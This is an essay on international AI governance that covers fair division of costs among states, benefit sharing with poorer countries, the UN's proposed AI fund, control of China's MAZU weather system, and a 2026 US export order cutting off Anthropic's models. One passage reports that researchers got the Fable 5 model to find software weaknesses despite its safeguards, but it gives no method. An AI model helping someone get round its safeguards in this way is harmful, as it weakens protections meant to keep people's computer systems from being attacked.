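Suppose ten states agree to test frontier models together. The programme costs $1 billion a year, and each state owes $100 million. If two refuse to pay, must the other eight pay more?

Murphy's answer is no. In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), he proposed that a principle of helping others should not demand more of people when they expect others to do less. On this view, each of the eight states still owes $100 million, and the programme gets only $800 million. Murphy sees helping people as a joint project in which everyone owes what they would owe if all did their part. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argued that utilitarianism's unfairness to the people who follow it is a bigger problem than how much it demands.

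In *Taking up the slack?*, the Oxford philosopher David Miller (2013) discusses the same problem, asking what justice requires of those who have done their part when others could have done theirs but have not. He applies the question to states, using fishing quotas and greenhouse gas targets as examples. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory*, Miller argues that the defaulters, unlike a tree that falls across the road, are moral agents, so they remain responsible for their failure and it would be wrong to pass the burden on to those who complied.

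The opposing case uses the example of ten children drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult ought to rescue one child, but if nine adults walk away, most people think the tenth should save as many children as she can. It makes no difference to the children whether the other adults left or a fallen tree kept them from the water.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska also object that Murphy has to choose a moment when everyone's share becomes fixed, and that any choice is arbitrary if people reach the pond one by one. States can partly avoid this problem because a treaty has a signing date. The other objection, that permanently fixed shares would stay the same even if the need shrank, is harder to answer. If a new method halved the cost of testing, nobody would think that each state still owed $100 million. And if a share can fall when there is less to do, it is hard to see why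 it can't rise when there is a shortfall.

This matters more when more states default. If *d* of *n* states default, taking up all the slack multiplies each remaining state's share by *n* / (*n* − *d*).

| States that default | Programme's income if the others pay only their fair share | What each remaining state pays to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $800 million | $125 million |
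| 5 | $500 million | $200 million |
| 9 | $100 million | $1,000 million |

If two states default, Murphy's rule saves each of the others an extra $25 million, which is a weak reason to leave a fifth of the tests undone. If nine default, the last state would have to pay ten times its share without the rule, and would have a much more serious complaint of unfairness.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts the complaint but directs it at the defaulters. People who do their part must also take up some of the slack, as long as the cost stays reasonable, and the defaulters wrong them as well as the people in need. On this view, the eight states should cover the missing $200 million, but they have a fair claim against the two that didn't pay.

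The two defaulters might answer that neither made any difference. Suppose the money was for a single secure testing centre, and $800 million would build nothing useful. Each could say that if it alone had paid, the project would still have been $100 million short. Parfit's reply to the two gunmen applies here, because the defaulters together stopped the centre from being built. Finley reaches a similar conclusion by treating each failure to help as a force that pushes in the wrong direction, even when it doesn't decide the result.

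An all-or-nothing project also strengthens the case for paying extra, because the last $25 million from each state determines whether the centre exists. But the extra money is wasted if even one of the eight states holds back. Parfit describes the natural solution, in which each state promises to pay on condition that all the others make the same promise.

The most practical objection to taking up the slack comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who feared that people would be more tempted to default if they knew others would cover for them. Finley replies that the defaulters would still be to blame, but has no answer if Cohen is only predicting how people would behave. The temptation is strong for governments, since many already have reason to free ride on AI safety.

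Finley's example of rescue at sea is not encouraging either. In 2013, after more than 300 migrants died in a shipwreck off the Italian island of Lampedusa, Italy's navy began a search operation that, by Finley's account, rescued some 200,000 people in a year. Italy found the cost too high and asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU replaced the Italian operation with a joint one, which critics say focused on guarding the border.

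The eight states should probably pay the extra $25 million each, but also penalize the two that defaulted. They could, for instance, withhold the test results from those two or require them to pay their arrears before rejoining. Withholding results would work badly if it left a dangerous model in use in those two countries.

### Tasks that split and tasks that do not

Testing is fairly easy to divide. One country's institute can specialise in cyberattacks and another's in medical advice, and the two can exchange results. Governments can also divide the training of officials. Money is the easiest to divide. Goodin's method works for tasks like these, especially if states name a substitute in advance. Goodin warns that appointing someone can make everyone else feel excused, like bathers who watch a lifeguard fail.

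Containing dangerous AI is different because the result depends on the least careful developer. If each of ten states independently has a 99% chance of getting through a year without one of its developers causing a catastrophe, the world has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through the year safely. If two of those states become careless and their chances fall to 80% each, the world's chance falls to 59% (0.99⁸ × 0.8²).

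The eight careful states cannot make up for this by being more careful themselves. Even if their controls became perfect, the world's chance would rise only to 64%. Persuading or helping one of the careless states to return to 99% would raise it to 73%, and doing so with both would return it to 90%. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the least careful state determines the danger.

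| Task | What the result depends on | What two defaults do | How the others can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for model tests | The total contribution | A fifth of the tests do not happen | Pay more |
| Building one secure testing centre | Reaching a fixed sum | Nobody gets a centre | Pay more, if all agree to |
| Finding a new safety method | The most successful team | Little, unless that team is in a defaulting state | Recruit or fund the team |
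| Containing dangerous models | The least careful developer | Everyone is in more danger | Help, inspect or put pressure on the two |

The philosophers' disagreement also changes when the task is containment. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that Murphy limits only duties to help others. A duty not to harm people binds everyone, whatever others do. A government that allows a company on its territory to release a catastrophic model is arguably doing something closer to harming people than to withholding help. If so, it cannot excuse itself on the grounds that it has paid its share of the testing programme or that another country is just as careless. Murphy's limit would excuse a state from covering its neighbours' shares, but not from controlling its own developers.

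### Nations or companies

The beach and pond examples involve individual people, and a state is not a person. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) gives the usual reason for thinking that states can have duties anyway, which is that they have definite members, a procedure for making decisions, and the ability to act on them. But large companies have these features too. Companies build nearly all frontier models, so their choices often determine the outcome, and some of them understand the dangers better than most governments.

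Comparing companies with Goodin's lifeguard suggests why they cannot carry the responsibility alone. Someone appoints a lifeguard and can dismiss an incompetent one. The public did not appoint the managers of OpenAI or Google, and people abroad cannot remove them. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors", according to International Policy Digest.

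Another difficulty is that a disaster might not be any one person's fault. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the 1980s, nearly 200 people drowned. An official inquiry found the company careless from top to bottom, but the courts could not identify an individual who was seriously enough at fault. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible. Murphy agrees that there may be a strong case for making companies legally liable, because this gives them a financial reason to improve, but he sees no point in moral blame that falls on no human being. Thousands of people work on a frontier model, so an AI disaster could easily resemble the ferry, and both sides of this argument would let a court make the company pay.

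When the victims are abroad, the company's home state also bears some responsibility. Goodin points out that international law in some ways demands more care towards foreigners than towards citizens. A government may let a factory's fumes damage its own people's property but not property across the border. The United States capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million, and Goodin notes that international law would not have accepted this limit if an accident in Detroit had polluted Canada. By the same reasoning, a law that shielded AI companies from large claims at home should not limit what foreigners could recover.

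A sensible division would therefore make the companies responsible for taking precautions and their home governments answerable to other states for whether the companies do so. This would put most of the work of containment on the American and Chinese governments.

### Leading powers or every state

China's state media accept, at least in words, that the leading powers have a special role. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) calls on major countries to "shoulder their responsibility" and quotes experts who describe AI as a shared asset of humanity. The article also serves Beijing's interests by presenting China as America's equal and blaming Washington for raising barriers to cooperation. But the idea that the leading powers have a special responsibility has good support in philosophy. Young thought that people with more power over a harmful process have more responsibility for changing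 it, and Goodin would assign duties to those able to carry them out. Rich countries with leading AI companies also did the most to create the danger.

A government's special responsibility for AI could turn into special authority over other states. A lifeguard can order people out of the water, and a government that calls itself the guardian of AI may expect similar obedience. Smaller states have good reason to ask for a say in the rules before they accept such a guardian.

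Young's model also supports the view that every state has some responsibility. She argued that even sweatshop workers share responsibility for changing the industry, because they have the strongest interest in reform and know the conditions best, although they often need outside help. Similarly, a country where chatbots give bad medical advice in the local language is best placed to document the failures. International Policy Digest warned that developing countries may suffer consequences of AI that they did not cause, so it would be unfair to expect them to pay for this work alone.

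A small country's actions can matter even if they are very unlikely to make the difference. Parfit makes this point about voting. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely divided state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. But the result affected about 200 million Americans, so a vote could be worth casting for someone who cared about all of them. Similarly, if an AI disaster would kill a million people, and better policing in a small country reduced the chance of it by one in 100,000, that policing would save ten lives on average.

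The case for including every state grows stronger as powerful models spread. The United States and China could control their own companies perfectly and still depend on police in other countries to stop an attack that uses an open-weight model already released.

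## How the costs and benefits could be split between countries

Governments that agree to act together on AI still have to settle who bears the cost and who enjoys the results.

### What countries would have to give

Safety research and model testing need money and computing power, which a country could supply directly. Countries able to train dangerous models would have to refrain from doing so. Some countries would have to host data centres, which take land, water and a lot of electricity. Somebody would also have to compensate the people who lose out, such as workers whose jobs AI takes over.

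Holding back on AI development is probably the largest of these burdens for the United States and China, and it is the hardest to measure because nobody can put a price on a model that was never trained. A ban on the biggest training runs would cost their companies a great deal and Kenya almost nothing, so American officials could reasonably ask for credit. But a government that earned credit for every abandoned project would have a reason to announce projects it never meant to finish.

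Hosting a data centre brings benefits as well as costs. The host country gets construction work, tax revenue and, in practice, the power to switch the machines off. A country with spare hydroelectric power might compete to host a shared data centre that a city short of water would refuse.

Compensation is difficult because it has to cross borders. If an American company's model replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the profits go mostly to the United States, and the worker has no claim on American unemployment insurance. The Philippine government would have to support her from a smaller tax base, unless other countries helped.

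### Four rules for sharing the cost

One rule would make those who cause a danger pay for it, as a factory pays to clean up a river it polluted. For AI, countries whose companies train frontier models would pay most of the cost. The rule encourages caution if countries pay less when their developers take more care. It is less clear how much to charge countries that make the chips or whose citizens buy the finished product.

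Another rule is that the countries that can afford to pay should do so. Norway is rich and has no frontier developer, so it would pay a lot towards a problem it did little to create. Norwegians might resent this, but a fund cannot collect much from poor countries, however much of the problem they caused.

The rule that those who gain should pay can lead to very different splits of the cost, depending on which gain is counted. If the gain is profit from selling AI, the United States owes most of the money. If the gain is protection from a catastrophe, everyone benefits, and a country could owe more because it has either more people to protect or more wealth to lose.

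Equal shares per person look unfair when compared with incomes. A fund of $100 billion a year would cost about $12 for each person in the world. That is roughly 0.01% of the average American's share of national income and 0.45% of the average Indian's, a proportion about 30 times as large.

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1999 that several principles of fairness lead to the same conclusion about climate change: rich countries should pay, because they had caused most of the damage and could best afford to repair it. For AI, the principles don't identify the same countries as clearly. Germany and Japan are rich but have few frontier models, while China has many and a much lower income per person.

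### What climate treaties did

Governments have argued over how to split the costs of protecting the climate for more than thirty years. They compromised on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state must help but some must do more than others. The 1992 UN climate convention adds "respective capabilities" to the phrase, so that it covers both a country's contribution to the problem and its ability to act.

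The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle by setting emissions targets. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, while developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

Governments never agreed on why rich countries should do more. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) explains that developing countries supported the principle because they held industrialised countries responsible for the greenhouse gases already in the air. The American delegation rejected that reasoning at the 1992 Rio summit. It agreed that rich countries should lead because of their wealth and expertise, but it accepted no liability for the past and no lighter duties for developing countries.

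The fixed division into two groups caused even more trouble. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Around 2006 China became the world's largest emitter but still had no target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the principle but added "in the light of different national circumstances", and each country now chooses its own target.

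Ray wanted to overhaul and revive the principle for the emissions that AI causes. Applying it to AI's dangers would be harder, partly because there is no good unit for measuring danger. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but the same amount of computing can train a weather model or a tool for hackers. A charge on computing power would therefore apply equally to careful and careless developers.

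The case for historical responsibility is also weaker for AI than for climate change. Carbon dioxide from the 1950s is still warming the planet, whereas a model that a company withdrew last year endangers nobody unless its weights are public. But the leading countries started the race, and their past research made the present models possible.

Exemptions would be more dangerous for AI than they were for the climate. The Kyoto Protocol could exempt countries with low emissions without losing much at first. If an AI agreement exempted a small country from the limits on dangerous training, a developer could build its next data centre there. It would therefore make sense for every state to accept the same limits, and for the rich or leading states to pay most of the cost of complying.

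### Dividing $100 billion

Suppose governments agreed to raise $100 billion a year for safety research, testing and compensation. In 2009, rich countries promised to raise that amount every year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. They first did so in 2022, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The table divides the $100 billion in four ways. The compute shares come from the UN scientific panel. They are based on where AI supercomputers are located and do not separate the EU or India from the rest of the world. National income is each country's 2024 GDP at market exchange rates, from the World Bank, and the population shares are also for 2024. The UN scale sets members' contributions to the UN's regular budget for 2025–2027.

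| Measure | United States | China | EU | India | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $75 billion | $15 billion | Part of $10 billion | Part of $10 billion | Part of $10 billion |
| National income | $26 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion | $4 billion | $36 billion |
| Population | $4 billion | $17 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion | $55 billion |
| UN scale | $22 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion | $1 billion | $35 billion |

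The UN scale starts from national income, then gives discounts to countries with low incomes per person or heavy debts. Other members make up the difference, but no country pays more than 22%. As a result, the United States pays less than its share of income, and China and the EU pay more than theirs.

American negotiators would object most strongly to the compute measure. A bill of $75 billion is about 0.26% of American national income and a quarter of what American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. They could fairly argue that many of the computers in the United States serve customers abroad. Charging only for the compute that trains models would meet this objection, but inspectors would then have to find out what each data centre was doing.

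China would pay $15–20 billion on every measure in the table. It could pay less by asking the fund to count chips by owner, because Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. The EU would prefer a split by compute or population to the UN scale, on which it would pay as much as the United States. India's bill would be lowest on the UN scale and by far the highest if costs were split by population.

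India might still defend equal shares per person in a different form, as it has done in climate talks. If every person is entitled to an equal share of the world's computing power, then countries that use more than their share should pay for the excess. The United States has 75% of the compute in the panel's data and 4.2% of the people, so its excess is 70.8 points. China is below its share, and all other countries together have 10% of the compute, so their combined excess is at most 10 points. The United States would then owe at least 70.8 ÷ 80.8 of the total, or about $88 billion. Its bill is smallest if everyone pays the same amount and largest if everyone is entitled to the same amount of compute, though both rules treat people equally.

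The compute measure comes closest to making those who cause the danger pay, but it would give governments a reason to hide chips, which inspectors need to count to check any limit on training. It would also make the fund depend on the United States. If the United States refused to pay, $25 billion would remain, compared with $78 billion under the UN scale.

A mixture would be more robust. If half of the money were raised in proportion to each country's compute and half in proportion to its national income, the United States would pay about $51 billion, China $16 billion and everyone else $33 billion. The US government would probably still refuse, since its current policy is to stay ahead and let companies develop AI. It would be more likely to agree if it could contribute partly in computing power or access to American models, since providing these also wins customers for American companies.

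### What poorer countries could receive

A government that pays little towards safety may still want a lot from the agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, compares three forms of benefit sharing.

| What others share | What a poorer country gains | What could go wrong |
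|---|---|---|
| Compute, data, skills and training methods | The means to build or adapt its own AI | One resource is little use without the others, and the wrong people may use them |
| Access to finished systems | Useful services without the cost of development | Many people are offline or cannot afford the price, and the supplier can withdraw |
| Money | Freedom to buy AI or something it needs more | Donors may not pay, and local officials may misuse the funds |

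Sharing resources gives the receiving country the most independence. It could receive credits for a cloud service, a place in a shared computing pool, or training for its engineers. UNCTAD would like a shared global facility modelled on CERN and a technical assistance centre like the one the UN has for climate technology. Such support is needed because more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to ITU figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

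But computers alone would not be enough. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022, so a country could pay to educate engineers who then move abroad. Dennis and colleagues also doubt that poorer countries can easily start making chips, though some might assemble them or build data centres.

Access to finished systems helps people sooner. But about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection when Dennis and colleagues wrote, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, but customers elsewhere could pretend to live there.

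Money is the most flexible benefit, because a government can spend it on whatever its country needs most, such as clinics. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The promise costs them little while such profits are unlikely. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until it earned about $1.1 trillion in a year, several times the largest annual profit in history. OpenAI had a similar rule that limited investors' returns, but dropped it when it restructured in 2025.

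A public body could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer countries. MacAskill's proposed joint project would similarly reserve a tenth of its equity for countries outside the project. Governments could also tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid, although only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

### Why leading countries might share

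Dennis and colleagues find three kinds of motive for sharing AI between countries. Some people want economic growth in poorer countries, and others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. Leading governments also share AI to win allies and customers, or to persuade other states to accept safety rules.

These aims can conflict. Free cloud credits help a start-up in Ghana, but if the start-up can use them with only one American provider, Ghana becomes more dependent on that provider. A government that has planned its health service around shared AI is also vulnerable if the supplier threatens to cut off access. Dennis and colleagues call this coercion, but the same threat might be the only thing that makes a country keep to a safety agreement. Such a threat is easier to justify when its conditions concern safety, apply to every recipient and are known in advance.

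The strongest objection to benefit sharing is that it could spread dangerous capabilities. AI that helps a public health laboratory track a virus might also help someone design one. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest giving access to the most capable systems through a controlled online service at first, and having cloud companies check that nobody uses shared computers to train high-risk models. These precautions leave the supplier in charge, so recipients have less independence.

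Sharing could also make a race more or less dangerous, depending on what is shared. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, giving technology to a rival narrows the leader's lead, which makes the race more dangerous. Giving the rival a share of the profits doesn't change the lead, and may reduce enmity because the rival would lose less by coming second.

Giving a rival money is therefore safer than giving it technology, at least in the model. But no payment would reassure a government that expected the winner to use superintelligence against it. The model better fits a middle-sized country that might start its own risky project mainly to avoid being left poor.

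Benefit sharing might also be unnecessary, because the market already spreads access fairly well among people with an internet connection and a suitable device. Prices have fallen, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. But the market does much less for people without electricity or skills, and nothing obliges companies to share their profits. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with AI applications for health, education and farming, which carry little risk.

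### The UN's capacity-building fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The following July, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres proposed starting the fund with $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions, mostly from governments and charities.

The fund would concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity. It would help each of them get basic computing power, data and skills, existing models, and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. Independent experts would judge the proposals, and some of the money would depend on results. Guterres expected a first group of countries to take two to four years to reach the next stage, where they could run pilot projects in fields such as health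 and farming.

The proposed $3 billion fund is small. The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. An equal split would give each about $33 million, roughly twice what the Dutch government spent on its single language model. The whole fund is less than half the cost of the hardware in the Colossus supercomputer.

Even so, Guterres needed new ways to raise the money. One was for technology companies to donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. He was encouraged by a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments made airlines' customers pay that charge, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time.

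In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General said he would soon begin consultations on the proposed global AI fund (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). By February 2026 he was asking for the full $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). In July 2026 the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still calling for the "establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

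Governments put capacity-building first in the UN's consultations, IT-Online reported, but they have not yet funded it. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the Dialogue received no new funds from the UN's regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff.

Other donors have moved faster, though their money often has a commercial purpose. The United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI in Africa in November 2025. A year later its export office was using a little over 10% of this, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The office supports Emirati exporters, sometimes by lending African governments the money to buy their products. Such loans can pay for useful data centres, but African governments have to repay them.

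The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are also implementing a joint scheme called AI 10 Billion, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). An African summit had announced a much larger $60 billion fund in early 2025. Guterres warned that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from. He also calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

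### What happened to earlier promises

Guterres offered the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model for the AI fund. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, so voluntary contributions can support a large institution for decades, but they can also shrink quickly. By February, donors had pledged only $11.85 billion of the $18 billion needed for 2026–2028, and nine of the ten largest had reduced their pledges, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026).

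Donors do not always pay what they pledge. The United States pledged $6 billion to the Global Fund for 2023–2025 and had paid $3.12 billion when Think Global Health published *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*. If donors cut spending on medicines that people already depend on, an AI fund that nobody depends on yet will find it hard to compete for the remaining money.

COVAX, the scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, is a closer test of a promise to share a scarce new technology. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran it with the World Health Organization and CEPI, a body that funds vaccine research. Countries would buy vaccines together. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 to protect the most vulnerable fifth of each participating country's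 population.

COVAX delivered its billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose in mid-January 2022, when fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine. It had shipped nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but most people in rich countries had been vaccinated two years earlier.

Rich governments joined COVAX but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for far more doses than they needed. They had money ready in 2020 while COVAX was still raising it, so they were ahead in the queue. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government restricted vaccine exports to keep doses for its own people, and large shipments to COVAX stopped for months.

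Advanced chips are scarce, as vaccines were, and a few companies make them. A fund that began raising money after a breakthrough in AI would have to bid for computing power against the world's richest companies. A government under threat could also restrict exports, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in mid-2026. Finished models are easier to share than vaccines because copying them costs almost nothing, but a country still needs computers to run them.

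COVAX would probably have done better with money in hand before the first vaccine was ready, and with suppliers in several countries. An AI fund could apply both lessons by paying now for a guaranteed share of future computing capacity in data centres on different continents. It would have to raise the money while AI still seemed affordable, and $3 billion would buy only a small share.

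## Who should control AI that serves the public in several countries

Giving a poorer country a finished AI system costs much less than helping it build one, but the country may then depend on a service that it cannot change or keep running. This dependence matters most where people rely on the system for their health, schooling, welfare payments or safety. MAZU, the weather-warning system that President Xi Jinping promised at WAICO's launch in July 2026, is a useful case because China supplies it in several forms that give users very different amounts of control.

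### How MAZU works

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA), China's national weather service, runs MAZU, a weather early-warning system. It is China's response to a UN campaign to give everyone on Earth early warning of dangerous weather by the end of 2027. China plans to support the system in 30 countries over five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026).

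Most users reach MAZU over the internet. *At MAZU's 'birthplace'* (Lin, Yu and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a screen where forecasters can watch live satellite images and compare predictions from weather centres in China, Europe, the United States and Japan. The platform also estimates how the weather will affect crops, fishing boats and buildings. A weather service can use it without powerful computers of its own, and more than 40 national services had signed up by July.

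Seven countries also had customised versions. In Pakistan, Chinese and Pakistani meteorologists developed forecasting tools together and added data from Pakistan's radar, while Jordan's version supports warnings in Arabic, according to ARY News' *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* (2026). The Shanghai weather service built the version for cities with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutes (Gong, 2025). A Shanghai team of about 50 people delivers and installs it and trains the local staff, according to ECNS's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026).

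Furrukh Bashir, a research director at Pakistan's weather service, told Global Times that MAZU gave officials extra days to organise evacuations during the 2026 monsoon. He is a partner in the project and was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, so a comparison of forecasts with and without MAZU would be better evidence. But his claim is plausible, because Pakistani forecasters previously had to gather the same information from several workstations.

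The newest form of MAZU is a box with its own computer and storage. It can run the system on site or connect to the cloud, and China delivered one to Sri Lanka on 1 November, according to Global Times' *China's Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026). Djibouti is getting a similar small terminal with built-in forecasting models, which predicts the weather three days ahead and updates every six hours. Local staff can send an alert with one click, according to the China Meteorological Administration's *MAZU-Djibouti 2.0 delivered to the Republic of Djibouti* (2026).

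### What a user country can change or switch off

A weather service that uses MAZU over the internet decides whether to trust a forecast and whether to warn the public, and it can stop using the system at any time. But it cannot alter the forecasting models, and it would lose access immediately if China closed its account. A country with a customised version has a say in which dangers the system covers and in what language, but it probably still needs Chinese engineers for any major change.

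The box offers the most independence, because it should keep working if the connection fails. But it would soon become less useful, because a local forecasting model needs fresh data from a global one. The weather in Djibouti three days from now depends on what is happening today over the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Without that data, Djibouti could still use its own instruments to predict the next few hours. It could also switch to the free global forecasts that European and American centres publish, if its staff knew how to connect them.

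China's public announcements about MAZU leave out the terms that matter most for control: who owns the data a country adds, whether the country may keep the models if it leaves, and how much notice China must give before ending the service. Private agreements may cover these points, but the people who depend on the warnings cannot check the terms unless one of the governments publishes them.

Someone also has to decide how likely a disaster must be before the system recommends a warning. Meteorologists have a simple rule for this. If taking precautions costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, people should act when the probability *p* of the disaster satisfies

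*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose closing a port for a day costs $300,000 and would prevent $1 million of damage if a flood came. The port should close if the chance of a flood is above 30%. A Mongolian herder who can spend $400 moving animals worth $10,000 should do so if the chance of a deadly storm is above 4%. At a 10% risk, the herder should move the animals and the port should stay open. These figures are invented, but a single threshold set in Beijing would serve some users badly. People who know what a false alarm costs locally should choose the threshold for their area.

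### Five possible controllers

Control of a system like MAZU could lie with the state that supplies it, the state that uses it, a company, an international organisation or everyone with a copy of its weights. The table shows the usual arrangement for each.

| Controller | Who sets the purpose | Who updates the system | Who sees the data | Who answers for errors | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
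| Supplying state | The supplier, though users choose from what it offers | The supplier | The supplier, if it runs the servers | The user's own agency, in practice | The supplier for everyone, each user for itself |
| Using state | Its government | Its engineers or contractors | Its government | Its government | Its government |
| Company | The company, within what customers negotiate | The company | The company, as the contract allows | The company, usually up to a limit in the contract | The company or its home government |
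| International organisation | Its member states together | Its staff | Its staff, under rules the members agree | Member governments, since courts can rarely hear claims against it | The members, by vote |
| Everyone, through open weights | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy, though new versions usually come from the developer | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Nobody, for all copies at once |

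Responsibility for errors is the weakest point of shared systems. If MAZU misses a flood, residents will blame their own weather service, although it did not build the models. Suing a foreign government is very difficult, and licences for open-weight models usually disclaim all liability. International organisations generally have immunity from national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and nearly 10,000 people died, but an American appeals court ruled in 2016 that victims could not sue the UN.

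The using state therefore ends up answering for errors under almost every arrangement. This is a strong reason to let it test, adjust and stop the system, because an official who is blamed for a mistake should have the power to prevent it.

Confidentiality matters more in health care than in weather forecasting. Rainfall figures are rarely secret, though radar coverage can interest a foreign army. Medical records are always sensitive, and if an AI assistant runs on a company's servers, hospitals have to send the company any records the assistant uses. For example, Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). This is a reasonable precaution against hackers, but a hospital abroad has to accept it or use another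 model.

An international organisation would give users the most formal influence over a foreign system, but it might be slow to agree on changes. A company can usually act faster, and its customers can leave for a competitor. But moving a health service to a new system takes months, and the company's home government may intervene in the meantime, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

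### What happened when the United States cut off Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

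| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available worldwide | Available to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Still mostly American users |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software weaknesses despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. If so, the embargo kept very little from hackers, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

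The immediate harm to public services was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) does quote a British member of parliament, Al Carns, as saying that hospitals had suddenly lost the model. The European Union lost more in one respect. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that the EU had just been offered Mythos 5 after weeks of negotiation, and that the offer lasted only days.

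An order covering all of a company's models would do much more damage. Individuals have already been cut off in a similar way. In 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, and he can no longer use American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council, which advises the French government, adds that keeping the servers in France would not prevent a cut-off, because an American company has to obey American law wherever its computers are.

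The embargo also changed the product for users everywhere. Anthropic worked with US officials on a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. Foreign users had no part in that decision. The Commerce Department could also bring back the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

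Americans at least had some ways to question the order. Members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation (Duncan, 2026). The official in charge of export controls had to tell a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order, though he said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. It had a serious argument, since the department had long advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export.

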